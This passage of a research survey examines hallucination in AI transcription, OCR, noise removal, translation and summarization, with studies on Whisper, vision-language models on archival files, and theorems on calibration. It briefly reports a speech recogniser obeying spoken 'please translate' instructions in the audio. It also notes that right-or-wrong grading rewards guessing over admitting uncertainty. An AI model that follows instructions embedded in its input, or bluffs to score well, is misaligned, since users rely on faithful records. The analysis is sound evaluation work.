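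Zolkepli's training experiment gives clearer evidence. Zolkepli trained Whisper large-v3 on each of two training sets with 33 different settings. The first set contained 36,183 clips, 77% of which had an empty correct transcript. The second set added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper often hallucinates. A model trained on the second set is therefore trained on examples of some of these phrases as real speech, and also learns that noise alone should produce no text.

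With the first set, no version recovered more than 60.2% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original model. The version that invented the least text produced words for only 7.1% of a collection of real recordings without speech, but it recovered 29.2% of the spoken phrases and made three times as many errors in English. Adding the spoken phrases reduced the amount of invented text in 31 of the 33 pairs and increased the share of phrases recovered in 32. Of the 33 models trained on both kinds of example, 29 also did better than the original model on both measures.

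The table compares the version Zolkepli considers best with the original model and with one of the Malay versions, which is based on a smaller Whisper model called turbo.

| Version | Words written over room noise | Spoken phrases recovered | Word errors, English audiobooks | Character errors, average of 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 51.1% |
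| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 168.1% |
| large-v3 trained on both kinds of example | 2.4% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The improvement came with more errors in transcribing ordinary speech, especially outside English. The new version still produced words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech. The original did so for 99.9%, but most of these recordings were included because the original had failed on them.

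The experiment doesn't show exactly why the additional clips worked. They supplied the stock phrases, but they also supplied more speech in more languages and reduced the proportion of empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. Other speech might have had some of the same benefit. The recovery test used the same kind of synthetic voices as the training clips, which probably made the gain look larger than it would be with real speakers.

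### A training fault or an unavoidable tradeoff

Invention and deletion are both errors of accuracy, so the theorem about realism and accuracy doesn't explain the conflict between them. An empty transcript is also perfectly realistic for a silent recording, whereas a collection of transcripts with repeated thanks to nonexistent viewers is not.

A different tradeoff applies when a sound might or might not be speech. As in the French license-plate contest, a guess is worthwhile only above a certain probability of being right, and that threshold rises with the harm of a wrong guess. With a higher threshold, a recogniser invents fewer words but deletes more spoken ones. A recogniser that already makes the best use of the sound can't reduce both errors, but any other can, by learning to estimate more accurately whether somebody spoke.

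Zolkepli's results show that Whisper was in the second position. Even a simple speech detector may show with near certainty that nobody spoke in a recording of an empty room. Most of the sentences Whisper produces over silence are therefore avoidable training faults, in which a strong prior for text outweighs clear evidence.

The realism theorem is relevant when noise hides part of a word, as in the recording that fitted both "faster" and "factor". As with the smudged digit, transcripts with a realistic mix of the two words would contain more mistakes than transcripts that always used the more likely one.

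Newer recognisers attach an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model, and they show more clearly how the language model's tendencies can override the audio, even when the sound is clear enough. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied four such recognisers in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*. When a speaker mixed Chinese and English, the recogniser sometimes translated part of the sentence instead of transcribing it. When a recording included the words "please translate", it sometimes carried out the instruction.

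For each token, Kuang and colleagues' remedy keeps only candidates that are at least 54.9% as probable as the model's first choice, then picks the one that best matches the sound. Without the probability limit, matching the sound ruined ordinary transcription. They applied the remedy to recordings that had caused hallucinations and examined 3,997 cases in which it changed the output and their detector had reported a hallucination. The new transcript was faithful in 28.8% of these cases and had an ordinary recognition error in 52.0%. Counting only the hallucinations that disappeared would have greatly overstated the method's success.

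### Transcripts used as records

Koenecke and colleagues warn that an invented sentence in a court transcript could influence a judgment, and that one in a patient's notes could list drugs nobody prescribed. Mei and colleagues raise similar concerns about AI systems that write medical notes. But neither group measured errors in clinics or courts. The studies above used research interviews, earnings calls, audiobooks and noise, so their results don't establish a hallucination rate for medical or legal work.

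A doctor or judge relies on the whole transcript, so the hallucination rate per transcript matters more than the rate per segment, and a low rate per segment can add up. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 segments of 10 seconds. If each had the 1.2% chance of hallucination that Whisper had in the interviews in early 2023, the transcript would have a 66% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI has improved Whisper since then, and a consultation may be easier or harder to transcribe than an interview about Cinderella.

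Someone who keeps the recording can check a doubtful sentence by replaying the audio or transcribing it again. Without the recording, the transcript has the same weakness as a file from a faulty Xerox scanner, because correct and invented text look alike. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that software flag uncertain segments for review instead of deleting them. This would avoid a choice between inventing a sentence and silently losing a real one.

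### Noise removal that changes the words

Noise-removal programs can change the words in a recording before a listener or speech recogniser receives it. Older programs mainly suppress the noise, which can leave the voice muffled or unnatural. Generative programs produce new speech that fits the noisy recording, and this speech can include clear sounds that the speaker never made, as can happen with speech codecs at low bitrates.

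*PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to 1,000 recordings, and echo to half of them, then cleaned them with several programs. A speech recogniser transcribed the results. UTMOS is an automatic score for how natural speech sounds, calculated without comparing the output with the original. Higher scores are better.

| Recording | Word errors | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording, untreated | 14.35% | 1.44 |
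| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.93% | 2.62 |
| StoRM | 45.94% | 2.55 |
| FlowSE | 30.13% | 1.74 |
| LLaSE-G1 | 36.58% | 3.17 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 21.32% | 4.09 |
| PASE | 7.49% | 3.09 |
| Clean original | 2.60% | 3.26 |

StoRM, FlowSE, LLaSE-G1 and Adobe's program all made the words harder to recognise than they were in the noisy recording. Adobe's program had the best sound score but more than twice as many word errors as TF-GridNet. It also changed the speaker's voice more than TF-GridNet or PASE did.

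Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff curve P(D) applies to noise removal because noise can hide speech sounds, and the distortion D can be the share of wrong words. But the rule that perfect realism at most doubles the lowest possible error holds only for squared error, so it doesn't limit word errors. UTMOS is also a poor substitute for realism as the theorem defines it. Adobe's output scored well above the clean originals, so the score rises with polish as well as with resemblance to genuine recordings.

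Even with these reservations, the theorem can't explain most of the errors in the table. PASE made fewer word errors and had a better sound score than TF-GridNet, StoRM and FlowSE, so those three were not at the frontier.

PASE gets a strong prior for speech sounds from WavLM, a network trained on 94,000 hours of recordings to fill in hidden stretches of speech. Rong and colleagues trained a copy of WavLM to produce, from noisy speech, the features that the original produces from clean speech. A second network turns these features back into sound, using information from an early layer of WavLM to preserve the speaker's voice. Without WavLM's earlier training, the first stage led to a word error rate of 38.62% instead of 7.62%. A strong prior can therefore reduce hallucination when it helps the system interpret the audio, although Whisper's prior for text does harm when the audio contains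 no words.

PASE's successor, *StuPASE* (2026), by Rong, Gao and colleagues, keeps the first stage but trains it on speech without artificial echo, and uses a more powerful sound generator. On a new test set, word errors fell from 13.95% with PASE to 11.57%, and UTMOS rose from 2.44 to 4.08. Adobe's program had more than twice as many word errors as StuPASE (25.97%) and a lower UTMOS (3.85), so its errors were largely avoidable too. Listeners also rated StuPASE highest for sound quality on the most difficult recordings.

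The researchers used Whisper large-v3 to count word errors in this second test. Some of the errors may be Whisper's own, and it may have missed others by filling in the right word from context where the cleaned speech contained a wrong sound.

The clean originals had a word error rate of 3.14% and a UTMOS of 4.28, so StuPASE came much closer to them in sound quality than in word accuracy. Cleaning can therefore hide unclear passages that a listener would otherwise have asked the speaker to repeat.

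## Document reading by vision-language models

Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts page images into text, increasingly works like Whisper, with a language model writing out the result. These vision-language models make fewer errors than older programs on many difficult pages. But they can also correct a misspelling, change a surname or fill an unreadable patch with fluent text, without marking the change in the transcript.

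### From page image to text

A vision-language model cuts the page image into small patches, and a vision encoder turns them into lists of numbers called image tokens. A connecting network converts the tokens into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes the transcript token by token, as Whisper's decoder does, but from an image instead of audio.

Older OCR software uses separate programs to find the text, divide it into lines and recognise the characters. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes two generations of Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. The earlier version recognised individual characters, while the later one uses a neural network to turn the image of a whole line into a sequence of characters. Line recognisers often use CTC, the method that ties a speech transcript to short frames of sound, so their output can't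 continue long past the end of the line.

These older systems also have some language priors. *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (2018) examines how line recognisers learn likely letter sequences as a side effect of training. But they fail differently from vision-language models. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers on old Greek and Arabic books. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text, added formatting codes or wrote Latin letters in Arabic lines.

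### Legible pages with altered words

On an ordinary page, a correct word could come from the image or from a good guess. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, separated the two by printing pages that contained deliberate errors. Their test collection, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents made from web text, of which 500 are in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways:

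- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". They didn't use this for Chinese.
- Random substitution replaces every character, giving "xkpmewqi".
- Look-alike substitution uses characters of similar shape, giving "stsndord".

When a word on a page has been altered, a faithful transcript reproduces the altered word. One study tested eight general-purpose vision-language models, five that specialise in OCR, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.42 for the specialised models and 6.90 for the general-purpose ones. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

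The table shows results for scrambled English pages. The last column gives the share of errors on altered words where the system restored the original word.

| System | Words wrong, clean page | Altered words wrong | Untouched words wrong | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 0.69% | 0.57% | 0% |
| docTR | 0.57% | 0.80% | 0.68% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35% | 0.60% | 0.41% | 0% |
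| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 3.00% | 2.18% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 3.95% | 2.93% | 31% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42% | 4.81% | 3.76% | 59% |

Lee and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as shares of all altered words, but the error rates they report are too low for that to be right. Qwen3.5-4B copied 97% of the scrambled words correctly and restored the original for fewer than 1% of them. olmOCR-2-7B restored the original for fewer than 3%.

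Most of the additional errors were in words that had not been scrambled. An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of which are scrambled in the altered version. At the rates in the table, olmOCR-2-7B makes two or three errors on a clean page. On a scrambled page, it gets about two of the scrambled words and 21 of the others wrong. These counts include omitted words, so skipped text may account for some of the increase.

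Copying exactly what is printed also requires being able to read the script. Tesseract never restored a scrambled English word, but it got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages, compared with 5% for Gemini-3-Flash.

### What happens inside one model

Lee and colleagues then looked for where in Qwen3-VL-4B's 36 layers the model restores a word. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model what it was. At each layer, they compared the model's internal activity for the original word and the altered one, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern.

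The internal patterns were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. At the last layer, similarity averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the look-alikes and none of the random strings, which resemble no real word. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose internal pattern had changed least, or about one in five of the words in that quarter. The model was most likely to restore words of four to six letters and restored none with eight or more.

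The model's attention, which controls how much each part of the image influences the output, was stronger on altered words than on originals in both early and late layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it, and that it restores a word when the internal pattern stays close to the one for the original word. The second conclusion is less certain because the last layer directly determines the answer, so its pattern would resemble the original whenever the model was about to write the original word. The similarity may therefore result from the restoration rather than cause it.

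### Errors that the page did not force

The theorem about realism and accuracy applies when the input leaves the original uncertain, but a clearly printed "prbolem" leaves little doubt. Suppose "problem" is 100,000 times as common as "prbolem", and the image of each swapped letter fits the printed letter 10,000 times better than the letter in the correct spelling. Across both letters, the image fits the misspelling 100 million times better. After accounting for how common each word is, the misspelling is still 1,000 times as probable as the correct word. An exact copy would also be perfectly realistic, since genuine pages contain misspellings.

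The vision-language model Gemini-3-Flash copied the same pages almost without error, which supports this conclusion. Scrambled words are the clearest evidence. Some look-alike swaps, such as "rn" for "m", are hard for anyone to see in small type, so a few of those errors may have been unavoidable. A larger model doesn't necessarily help. In the Qwen3.5 family, scrambling raised the word error rate by 0.97 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and by 1.44 points for a 27-billion-parameter one.

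Instructions help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, the increase in word errors on scrambled pages fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points. But its error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Sometimes the evidence is on the page but doesn't reach the language model. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into as few as 64 image tokens. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ordinary English text and on random letters. At the smallest setting, its precision was 88.0% on English text and 19.8% on random letters. At the largest of the three settings tested, it was 97.9% and 61.7%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, scored 89.5% on random letters. With so few tokens, the language model may be unable to recover the right letters, just as a decoder can't recover a digit from a file that is too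 small. The designers could prevent the error by using more tokens.

In other cases, the model finds the right place and still gives the wrong answer. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that read the bus number 727 as the more common 720 while its attention was on the correct digits. Enlarging the areas that received the most attention raised Qwen-VL's score on document questions from 77.3 to 84.1. The paper argues that models give too little weight to evidence they have already found. But enlarging an area also gives the model more pixels per character, so better perception could explain some of the gain.

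Product codes are a real-world equivalent of the random letters, because context gives no clue to the next character. Lee and colleagues had systems extract ten-character codes from 150 real compliance documents and scored the systems out of 100 for finding all the codes without adding wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35.3 and Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8 when working directly from the images. A system that used docTR to read the text and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the codes scored 96.1. Claude may have been better than the Qwen models at locating codes, so the comparison doesn't measure reading alone.

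### A dictatorship's files on microfilm

Uruguay's Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly produced by government agencies during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Researchers use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct state violence. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages cleared for release. They told the systems that accepted instructions to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text.

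The character error rate (CER) is calculated like the word error rate but counts characters. The best vision-language model tested was Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, which generates intermediate text before answering. Its median CER was 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. But docTR had the lower average CER, at 10.23% compared with 11.17% for Qwen 3.6. Vision-language models did very well on most pages but occasionally left out large parts of a page or got stuck in a loop, often at a long row of dots.

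Comparing the transcripts with the pages also showed that several models silently and inconsistently corrected spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected the typist's "avejas" but kept "permamentes". docTR reproduced misspellings as printed, except where it misread letters.

More seriously, vision-language models replaced some names of people and countries with different ones. In most of these cases the print was clearly legible, so the models had overridden what was on the page. They also added names to lists of people. A historian using such a transcript could place the wrong person at a meeting or in a prison.

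Most of the models that Gardella and colleagues compared wrote plausible words for one patch with no readable text, and the words differed between models. The instructions allowed a gap, so the models didn't have to guess. Gardella and colleagues give selected examples of these errors but don't count them, so their study can't establish how many names a typical transcript gets wrong.

### Why one wrong surname barely changes the score

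Character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) count every error equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. Suppose a police report has 2,000 characters in 300 words, and a model changes the surname Medina to Molina. Two characters and one word are wrong, so the CER is 0.1% and the WER is 0.3%. Another program gets every letter right but drops one accent from each of 40 words, giving a CER of 2% and a WER of 13%. The second transcript scores much worse on both measures, even though the first one names the wrong person.

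In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) addressed this by marking 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifiers on the same 175 pages and counting how many appeared exactly in each transcript. For this comparison, they calculated CER over all the pages together.

| System | CER | All marked items exact | People's names exact |
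|---|---|---|---|
| Surya-OCR | 8.15% | 67% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 9.78% | 85% | 85% |
| docTR | 10.82% | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 14.08% | 68% | 59% |

Surya-OCR had the lowest CER but missed nearly half of people's names. Qwen 3.6 did much better on names with its reasoning mode off, even though the reasoning mode had the lowest median CER in the earlier study. These results show that a vision-language model can preserve names better than a traditional program, despite the substitutions Gardella and colleagues found.

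Many of docTR's errors were small, such as a missing accent or an n in place of ñ. When Mariño and colleagues allowed up to two wrong characters, docTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth. This tolerance is useful when someone is searching for a name they already know, but it also counts Molina as a correct reading of Medina. In an identity number, a single wrong digit can identify a different person.

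Even the exact count doesn't detect invented names, because it only checks whether the real ones are present. A transcript could include all the real names, add three invented people and still score 100%. An archive would need to count the additions separately.

### Training a model to leave a gap

FaithC4 tests whether a model copies what it can read, whereas *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does when part of the text is blurred or covered. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test items based on documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. The model must answer a question from the document and report which characters are clear and which are not.

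In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered e and a completely hidden t and i. The model should include the e, because a person could still recognise it, but list it as unclear. It should leave a space for the hidden letters.

He and colleagues first trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters on worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is

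reward = c₁·s_unclear + c₂·s_clear + c₃·s_answer

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights. Each s measures the similarity between the model's text and the reference, calculated as 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. If the model fills in "Beautiful", two of the nine characters differ from the reference, so s_answer is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. Leaving the gap scores 1. The reward therefore penalises a guess about hidden letters even when it is correct, whereas the French licence-plate contest rewarded guesses that were likely enough to be right.

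The table gives average similarity scores out of 100.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained on examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained on examples and rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

Training clearly helped, and the model had most of its advantage over the others before the reward stage. He et al. describe its 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the scores measure similarity and don't count invented characters. GPT-4o's score of 23 for clear characters also suggests it had trouble with the required sorting, since it came much closer to the trained model on ordinary OCR questions. The trained model had practised this format, partly on receipts from a collection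 that also supplied test items.

Without retraining the model, other methods decide whether to accept its reading. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers to predict misreadings from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were 7.6% better at deciding when to withhold an answer than the best of the alternatives, which included asking the model how confident it was.

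Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, have a model read five slightly shifted or resized versions of an image and release the text only if enough of the readings agree. In one test on 3,000 images of words, the method released text for 89.5% of them. Of the released texts, 77% were exactly right, compared with 13% of those withheld. The method separates easy images from hard ones, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every reading.

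### When to correct and when to copy

Correction is useful when the reader wants the meaning and the context leaves little doubt. Someone listening to a scanned letter through a screen reader gains nothing from hearing "prbolem", and a search engine will find more pages if it recognises old or mistaken spellings. "Beautiful" is easy to recover even when only "Beau" and "ful" are legible. A model that left the gap would follow the visual evidence strictly, but its transcription would be less useful to the reader.

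A transcript must be literal when the exact characters matter. Lee and colleagues give legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as examples. Mariño and colleagues add historical linguistics, which studies the spelling variations that correction removes. Names and codes must be copied exactly in almost any document, because a rare surname can look like a misspelling of a common one and a code has no standard spelling to correct it to.

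The effect of correction also depends on the language. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct OCR output without the page image. The corrections significantly improved the text from four of seven systems in Greek but worsened the text from six of seven in Arabic.

Literal copying need not produce more errors. In the same study, the traditional recogniser Kraken, trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 3.1% in Arabic, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model. In Greek, Kraken tied for first place at 4.1%. To reach this accuracy, however, Kraken needs suitable training pages, which many collections lack.

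Speed also matters for a large archive. Mariño and colleagues measured 53.9 seconds per page for Qwen 3.6 and 0.57 for docTR. At those speeds, processing three million pages one at a time would take about five years with Qwen 3.6 and 20 days with docTR.

An archive can keep a literal transcript with its gaps marked and store a corrected version separately for searching. If both link to the page image, a researcher who searches for "Núñez" can find a report where the typist wrote "Nuñes" and check the spelling on the page.

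## Translation and summarization

A faithful translation or summary has to preserve the meaning of its source, since a translation replaces the source's words and a summary drops most of them. Readers therefore cannot check either one letter by letter, as they can a transcript. In both tasks, the system receives the complete source, unlike a program that restores a damaged photograph. The theorem about realism and accuracy has a version for translation, but a translation can lose accuracy under it without getting the meaning wrong. The theorem gives no general reason why a system would have to make anything up when it summarizes.

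### The theorem for translation

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, extend Blau and Michaeli's image theorem to translation. They define the accuracy of a translation system Q as

A(Q) = −E[Δ(x, yʳ, yᶜ)]

where x is the source text, yʳ is a reference translation, usually by a professional, and yᶜ is the system's translation. Δ measures how far the system's translation departs from the source, the reference or both. One such measure, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters. Another, Comet, uses a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

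They define naturalness as

N(Q) = −D(Q_y, R_y)

where Q_y is the distribution of all the system's translations, R_y is the distribution of text in the target language that serves as the standard, and D is a distance between the two. The highest possible naturalness is therefore zero. As with realism in images, this is a property of the whole output, so a system that returned random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural.

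The function A(N) is the best accuracy any system can achieve with a naturalness of at least N. Flamich and colleagues use the same arguments as for images to prove that A(N) never rises as N increases and that it is concave if D is convex. Near either end of the curve, a small gain in one quality can therefore require a large loss in the other.

One example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that detail but sounds odd. A system that always translated "Lehrerin" as "female teacher" would use that phrase far more often than English writers do.

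The natural version in this example leaves something out but contains nothing false. Translating in the other direction is riskier. The usual German words for a teacher are "Lehrer" for a man and "Lehrerin" for a woman, so a natural translation of "My teacher is nice" tends to imply a sex that the English sentence doesn't specify. Choosing the wrong word introduces a substitution error, but the sentence remains fluent. The neutral word "Lehrkraft" avoids the guess but sounds formal.

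### The choice of a standard for natural text

A flat line also never rises and is concave, so those two properties don't prove that accuracy and naturalness conflict. Proving that requires a separate argument about R_y. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if the distribution of its translations equals R_y exactly. Flamich and colleagues argue that R_y should not depend on the source language or on the pairs of texts used to measure accuracy. Otherwise, the standard for natural German would differ between translations from English and translations from Japanese. If R_y is independent of both, an exact match would be a coincidence, so they conclude that virtually every practical case involves a tradeoff.

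This premise makes sense for detecting "translationese", the habits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. But it also means that translations are judged on their subject matter. Suppose 60% of the source sentences are about football, compared with 20% in the standard. To match the standard, a translator would have to change the subject of at least 40% of the sentences. For the same reason, an image translator added or removed tumours when its training images had the wrong share of sick patients. A standard with the same mix of topics as the source would avoid this. Flamich and colleagues allow different standards for different fields, but a standard chosen to fit the source texts is no longer fully independent of them.

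The argument is also weaker when several translations are equally accurate. A measure based only on meaning may give "sofa" and "couch" the same score. A designer can then choose whichever word makes the output more natural without losing accuracy. Researchers therefore have to measure how much accuracy and naturalness conflict. Flamich and colleagues expect the conflict to be mild for closely related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger for distant ones, such as German and Japanese.

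They also prove a result without the independence premise, this time comparing output with human translations of the same kind of texts. If a source text can have more than one human translation, the most accurate system is not guaranteed to produce output with the same distribution as the human translations, whichever accuracy measure is used. Even if the distributions match for one collection of texts, an arbitrarily small change in the collection can make them differ.

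Suppose translators render "Can you help me?" in German with the formal "Sie" 70% of the time and the informal "du" 30% of the time, and nothing in the source indicates which is appropriate. As with the smudged digit that could be a 6 or an 8, always choosing the likelier option agrees with the reference more often (70%) than matching the human proportions does (58%). But while a wrong digit is an error, both German sentences are acceptable translations, so the lost accuracy here is only disagreement with one translator's choice. A measure that compared only the meaning of the source and the output could score both versions equally, and the tradeoff would disappear.

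### Results from a translation competition

Flamich and colleagues tested the theory on data from WMT24, a 2024 machine translation competition. To estimate the curve for English to German, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 candidate translations of each test sentence. They measured accuracy with chrF and Comet. For naturalness, they used a smaller language model, Gemma 2, to calculate how predictable each translation was, and compared the average with that of 20,000 entries from German news. For each sentence, they then selected the candidate with the highest value of

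accuracy + β × (average log-probability per token)

and varied β, the weight on naturalness, from 0.0001 to 10,000. The resulting curves fell as naturalness increased and were concave.

The method guarantees a curve of this shape, though Flamich and colleagues regard the shape as confirmation of the theory. When one picks the candidate with the best weighted sum of two scores from a fixed set, raising the weight on one score can't improve the other, and the average scores of the selected candidates always lie on a concave frontier. The experiment does show that the most accurate candidates were often not the most predictable ones. The curve is also too optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because they used the reference to pick the best candidate separately for each sentence, which a real translator can't do.

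All the competing systems fell below the estimated curves, and the systems that people rated highest were closest to them. In human ratings of English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese translations, accuracy and fluency rose together among weaker systems, but among the strongest, better accuracy tended to come with worse fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel had optimized its system for Comet. The system led on the automatic scores and was strong on accuracy, but its fluency was weaker and people preferred other systems.

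This is better evidence because it comes from people and real systems, but part of the pattern is again automatic. No system on the frontier is beaten on both ratings, so any system there with better accuracy than its neighbour must have worse fluency. The informative result is that no single system was best at both, though a later system could still improve on all of them on both ratings.

In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy and fluency are positively correlated across a collection of texts but trade off among translations of the same passage. This reversal explains an old disagreement about whether the two go together. Suppose an easy sentence has two translations, one scoring 9 for accuracy and 8 for fluency, and the other scoring 8 for accuracy and 9 for fluency. A hard sentence also has two translations,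 one scoring 4 for accuracy and 3 for fluency, and the other scoring 3 for accuracy and 4 for fluency. For each sentence, the more accurate translation is less fluent. But across all four translations the correlation is 0.92, because the translations of the easy sentence score higher on both measures.

Lim and colleagues describe the tradeoff with Bayes' rule. For a translation y of a source x, they treat the prior, p(y), as fluency and the likelihood, p(x|y), as accuracy. If two translations of the same sentence are equally probable given x, the one with the higher p(y) must have the lower p(x|y).

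### Whether the argument reaches summaries

The proof that A(N) never rises doesn't rely on any property specific to translation, so it would also hold if x were a document, yʳ a human summary and R_y a collection of human summaries. But accuracy would then mean closeness to one person's summary, and another summary can mention different facts without saying anything false.

A measure of faithfulness would count the statements in a summary that the document doesn't support. The lowest possible count is zero for every document, because a summary can always repeat something the document says. Image compression differs mainly in that a decoder has to fill every pixel, even where the file contains little information, whereas a summary can leave a subject out. A 100-word limit forces the summarizer to omit most of a long report, but not to invent anything.

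A summary can still mislead by what it omits. If a report says that a drug worked in mice, a summary that drops "in mice" makes a claim the report doesn't support. A word limit doesn't force this error, since the summary could leave out the whole result.

To prove that some invention is unavoidable, one would have to show that faithful summaries can't have the same distribution as the genuine summaries chosen as the standard. Suppose that 40% of genuine news summaries give a person's age, but only 25% of the articles to be summarized contain one. A system that matched the standard would have to invent an age in at least 15% of its summaries. More generally, for any set S of possible summaries,

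share of unfaithful summaries ≥ R(S) − P(S can be supported)

where R(S) is the share of genuine summaries that belong to S, and P(S can be supported) is the share of documents that support at least one summary in S. If this difference is never positive for any S, a version of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, shows that a system can be perfectly realistic and perfectly faithful at once.

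Realism and faithfulness can conflict in summarization only if the human-written summaries used as the standard for realism were written for a different kind of document or contain statements their documents don't support. Otherwise, the people who wrote those summaries have already achieved both goals.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 count by Maynez and colleagues, who found hallucinations, or statements the source doesn't support, in almost 77% of the human reference summaries in XSum, a popular news collection. A system trained to imitate those summaries learns to add unsupported details. The remedy is better training examples, since an article can be summarized without such additions.

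### Why language models make up rare facts

The best-known proof that language models must hallucinate deals with a different situation, in which the model has no source document. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from other facts. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

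hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents divided by n, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up, on average, with that probability in real text.

If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. The argument uses MF, a statistical estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements outside the sample. Nearly all of it goes to falsehoods, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model has no basis for separating them.

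The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples, each with no false statements and at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala relax this condition in other versions.

The bound can easily be too weak to be useful. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is negative unless more than 82% of birthdays appear exactly once. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version with weaker assumptions gives no information when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested whether the bound could be used as an equation to predict hallucination rates. The coefficients varied widely with the model and the data, so the paper treats the relationship as qualitative.

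*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that includes questions and the answer "I don't know". It implies that if 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, the model's error rate is at least about 18% minus its miscalibration.

These proofs don't show that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would make no errors but would not be calibrated. The bound matters most for models trained only to predict text, because that training encourages calibration. Later training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse.

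Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to the way researchers grade models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. The French licence-plate contest used the same principle with a threshold of one third.

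### Why these results don't cover summaries

A summarizer doesn't have to guess about facts it has never seen, because the document is part of its input. Kalai and Vempala therefore write that there is "no clear statistical argument" that a model must hallucinate about a source it has been given, as in translation or summarization. They reason that if someone can detect unsupported statements by comparing the output with the source, a system can discard outputs that contain them.

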